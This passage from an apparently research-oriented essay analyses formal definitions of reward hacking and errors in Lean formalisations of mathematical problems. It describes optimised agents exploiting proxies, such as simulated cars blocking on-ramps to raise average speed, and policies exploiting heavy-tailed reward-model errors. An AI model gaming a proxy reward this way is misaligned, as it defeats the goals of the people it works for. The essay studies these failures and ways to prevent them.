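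The paper's main theorem is that, on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank the policies identically. The abstract leaves out the second case, so its version of the theorem is false. Doubling a reward never changes which policy is better, so a reward and its double are unhackable even when neither is constant.

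The cleaning robot example from the same paper shows why randomness matters. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean all three with probability 10%, otherwise do nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 |

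The rewards are unhackable on the first three policies. The proxy gives the same value to cleaning the kitchen and doing nothing, but it never reverses the true order. Adding the random policy makes the rewards hackable, because its proxy value is higher than that of cleaning the kitchen (0.2 versus 0) but its true value is lower (0.3 versus 1).

The general proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. Each reward therefore has a direction in which value rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other, and adjusting a stochastic policy's probabilities can produce that step. Restricting attention to good policies doesn't avoid this, because the same argument works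 among policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score.

### Are proxies dangerous, or is the definition too strict?

Suppose an agent has three options with true rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the proxy gives them 10, 5.01 and 0. A policy that picks the first option with probability 50.05% and otherwise the third has an expected reward of 5.005 on both measures. The proxy ranks the second option above this policy, but the true reward ranks it below, so the rewards are hackable. But this mistake reduces the true reward by 0.005, and no mistake with this proxy can reduce it by more than 0.01. An agent that fully optimises the proxy picks the first option, which also has the highest true reward.

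The definition puts this proxy in the same class as one that rewards the exact opposite of what the owner wants. By Carnap's criteria, the definition is exact and simple but not very similar to what people mean by reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that you can know two rewards are hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy does well or badly.

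Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They chose it because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through, and a sudden improvement on the proxy can bring completely different behaviour. But the definition also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes. It won't solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing proxy would undervalue solving climate change.

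They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The second half doesn't follow, as the example with 5.01 shows. The theorem does rule out safety arguments that rely on an imperfect proxy never misranking two policies. A safety argument for an imperfect proxy has to limit the policies, the amount of optimisation or the size of the errors instead.

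### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues state a more hopeful theorem for finite sets of policies. For any true reward, there is a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but does not rank all the policies the same way the true reward does. The theorem requires only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts.

As printed, the statement fails for a set of exactly two policies. If one policy has a higher true reward than the other, a non-constant proxy either ranks them the same way, so the rankings are identical, or reverses them, so the true reward and proxy are a hackable pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. It treats the omission as a minor oversight, which seems fair because the condition excludes only degenerate sets.

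The same paper applies the definition to world models. A learned model and the real environment form an *exploitable* pair if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the environment. Again, almost every imperfect model is exploitable on a large enough set of policies. The paper then relaxes the definition to count a reversal only if the two policies' scores differ by more than ε in both the model and the environment. Whether a model is exploitable then depends on how accurate it is. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, ε is 1, and the model's predictions are off by at most one percentage point in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), planning is safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. With a model a hundred times more accurate, planning is safe up to 101 steps.

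### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from how designers choose proxies. A designer who wants to reduce commuting times might reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore defined reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A proxy qualifies if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

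In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

The definition also led to a theorem. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be a policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

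$$G_1 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(G_2 - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. If $r = 0.9$, $G_2 = 2$ and $\chi^2 = 9$, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.77 standard deviations. At $\chi^2 = 25$, the guarantee is gone. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty based on this formula, the traffic reward rose to −1,150, better than the base policy.

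Without a penalty, even a high correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward guarantees very little. Suppose a base policy gives good answers half the time, which score 1 on both rewards, and otherwise gives poor ones, which score 0 on both. The exception is one answer in a million, which has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −100. The correlation is about 0.98, but the policy that maximises the proxy gives the exceptional answer every time, and the average true reward falls from about 0.5 to −100.

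Other researchers have since built on the definition, which counts in its favour by Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking as defined. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than a single one.

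The definition still needs someone to supply the true reward. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward for a smaller one. They found that the larger model could be hacked too, so they didn't train a policy on it directly.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when this penalty is enough. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and the answer depends on how likely extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

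Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy could raise the chance of an error above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only 0.0004 bits. If the error were normally distributed with the same spread, the same increase in reward would require a KL divergence of at least 216 bits. So under heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL penalty and no gain in utility. The choice of penalty matters a lot, because the change from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 100 million.

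Kwa and colleagues also state a positive theorem. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected utility grow without limit. The printed theorem omits the independence condition, although they later say it is required.

An example from the paper shows why. Utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when utility is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from large errors inside that band, so the expected utility never grows beyond the band. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because outputs at the top of the band need the smallest error to reach a given score. The paper's point still holds, since the expected utility does not go to infinity.

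Taken literally, the negative theorem never applies to a language model with a limited context, because the model has finitely many possible inputs and so the error has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an error as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to large values. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. But other researchers have found that optimising such models too hard reduces the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are not independent in practice.

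*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how much optimisation of a proxy reward is too much. Its theorem states that as this optimisation gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The paper describes boundedness as its only assumption about the true reward, but boundedness can't be enough. If optimisation shifts a normally distributed proxy score upwards, and the true reward is the sine of that score, the average true reward keeps rising and falling as optimisation increases.

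The definitions disagree even about simple cases:

| Proxy | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect (10, 5.01, 0) | Hackable | Not hackable, since the best proxy score is also truly best | Error is bounded, so no heavy tail |
| Fooled once in a million answers | Hackable | Hackable | No heavy tail, but no guarantee either, since the error depends on the utility |
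| Heavy-tailed error, independent of utility | Hackable | Not hacking, since utility falls back to the base policy's level but no lower | Catastrophic: all the optimisation is wasted |

### Misstated problems in Lean

Checking the proofs in Lean would have exposed the missing conditions in the theorems about finite policy sets and light-tailed errors, because the proofs would have failed. But Lean would have accepted a definition of "hackable" that ignores how bad a mistake is.

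*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of formal mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open problems. By the paper's latest revision, the collection had grown to 7,559 statements, and contributors had found and fixed 291 *misformalisations*, statements that differed from what was meant.

| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Lean parsed the notation differently from what the writer expected | 9 |
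| Lean's version of a concept behaves differently from the usual one | 103 |
| The writer mistranslated the problem, for example by dropping a condition | 140 |
| The source relied on a convention it didn't state | 23 |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 |
| The source itself was mathematically wrong | 1 |

One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been automatically true.

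The collection also includes a case in which an AI system solved the problem as written but not the one intended. It concerns colouring the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a colour. The three smallest infinite sizes are written ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In the 1960s Paul Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether some graph with ℵ₂ points needs ℵ₂ colours, even though every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀. A later paper by Erdős omitted "at most", and a draft of the problem in Lean required exactly ℵ₀. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, found a trivial solution to that draft.

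A short argument shows that no graph satisfies the draft. If we colour any ℵ₁ points with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them. No two of these points are linked, so that part of the graph needs only one colour, but the draft requires ℵ₀. This argument has no bearing on the question Erdős and Hajnal had in mind.

Sometimes a faithful translation reproduces a mistake in the source. Another Erdős problem is to find when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by more than a multiple of $\log n$. Setting $a = n$ makes the two expressions equal. The intended problem also has an upper limit on $a+b$, which excludes this solution.

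Even statements that have passed review contain errors. Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed sample of 100 and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

### Testing a statement before proving it

Contributors to the collection now test definitions by proving *sanity lemmas*, small facts that should obviously hold. For example, it would have been impossible to prove under the faulty definition that $1 + x$ has only odd coefficients. The collection contains 2,144 such statements, and nearly all of them have proofs.

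Known cases also help check a formal statement. Contributors who state an open conjecture about Hadamard matrices, which are certain grids of 1s and −1s, can also state the sizes that mathematicians have already settled. If a prover then refutes a settled case, something is wrong with the definitions. Trying specific cases would also have helped with reward hacking. Trying the finite-set theorem on two policies shows that the theorem lacks a condition, and trying the definition on the nearly perfect proxy shows how strict the definition is.

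Several people can also formalise a claim independently and try to prove their versions equivalent. If the versions aren't equivalent, either someone has made a mistake or the original claim was ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because everyone may have copied the same error from the source.

Finally, a prover can search for an easy proof or refutation of a statement. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and refute statements throughout the collection, and people inspect what it finds. Firsching and colleagues report that these inspections mostly turn up misformalisations. This isn't surprising, because a prover settles easy statements first. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are misformalised in a way that gives them a trivial proof, and a prover proves all of those but only 2% of the rest. It will return about 49 proofs, and 30 of them will be of statements that nobody meant.

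Some questions ask for a value, such as the smallest number with a certain property, as well as a proof. A solver could answer "the smallest number with that property" and prove this correct. The collection therefore keeps the answer separate from the proof, so that a person can judge whether the answer is informative.

### When proofs are cheap

Proving or refuting a precise statement is getting much cheaper. Given access to Lean, Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of the 100 statements in the audited sample, all of them already known results. A more elaborate system from Google DeepMind costs up to $100 per problem. In alignment theory, language models have helped prove the theorem on natural latents and refuted the conjecture about estimators that always beat sampling. In both cases, people wrote the statement and had to decide what the result meant.

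Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has founded a non-profit called Resolution around this change, with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on automated research. Its founders argue that theory is a better filter for AI-generated work, since "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check proofs. He also said that AI companies do hardly any theory.

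A filter of this kind removes invalid proofs but lets through valid proofs of the wrong statement. The founders of Resolution seem well aware of this, and write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They also expect their theories to be toy models, so an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. Irving thinks better definitions may be easy to find because so few people have looked for them. He named reward hacking as an existing concept in the field that still has "holes and gaps".

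Tom Reed, interviewing Irving for 80,000 Hours, mentioned that some people doubt whether theory can apply to a problem as poorly specified as alignment. Irving replied that experiments have worked well so far but may stop being a guide once systems exceed human ability. His reply gives a reason to want more than experiments, but it doesn't answer the doubt about specification. Resolution's founders also concede that mistakes in work guided by research taste can be very hard to catch, and they cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a fuller account of such worries.

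The history of debate supports the plan to combine proofs with experiments. Experiments with human debaters revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the 2018 theorem didn't cover, and Irving says it was easy to write down a theoretical model of the problem afterwards.
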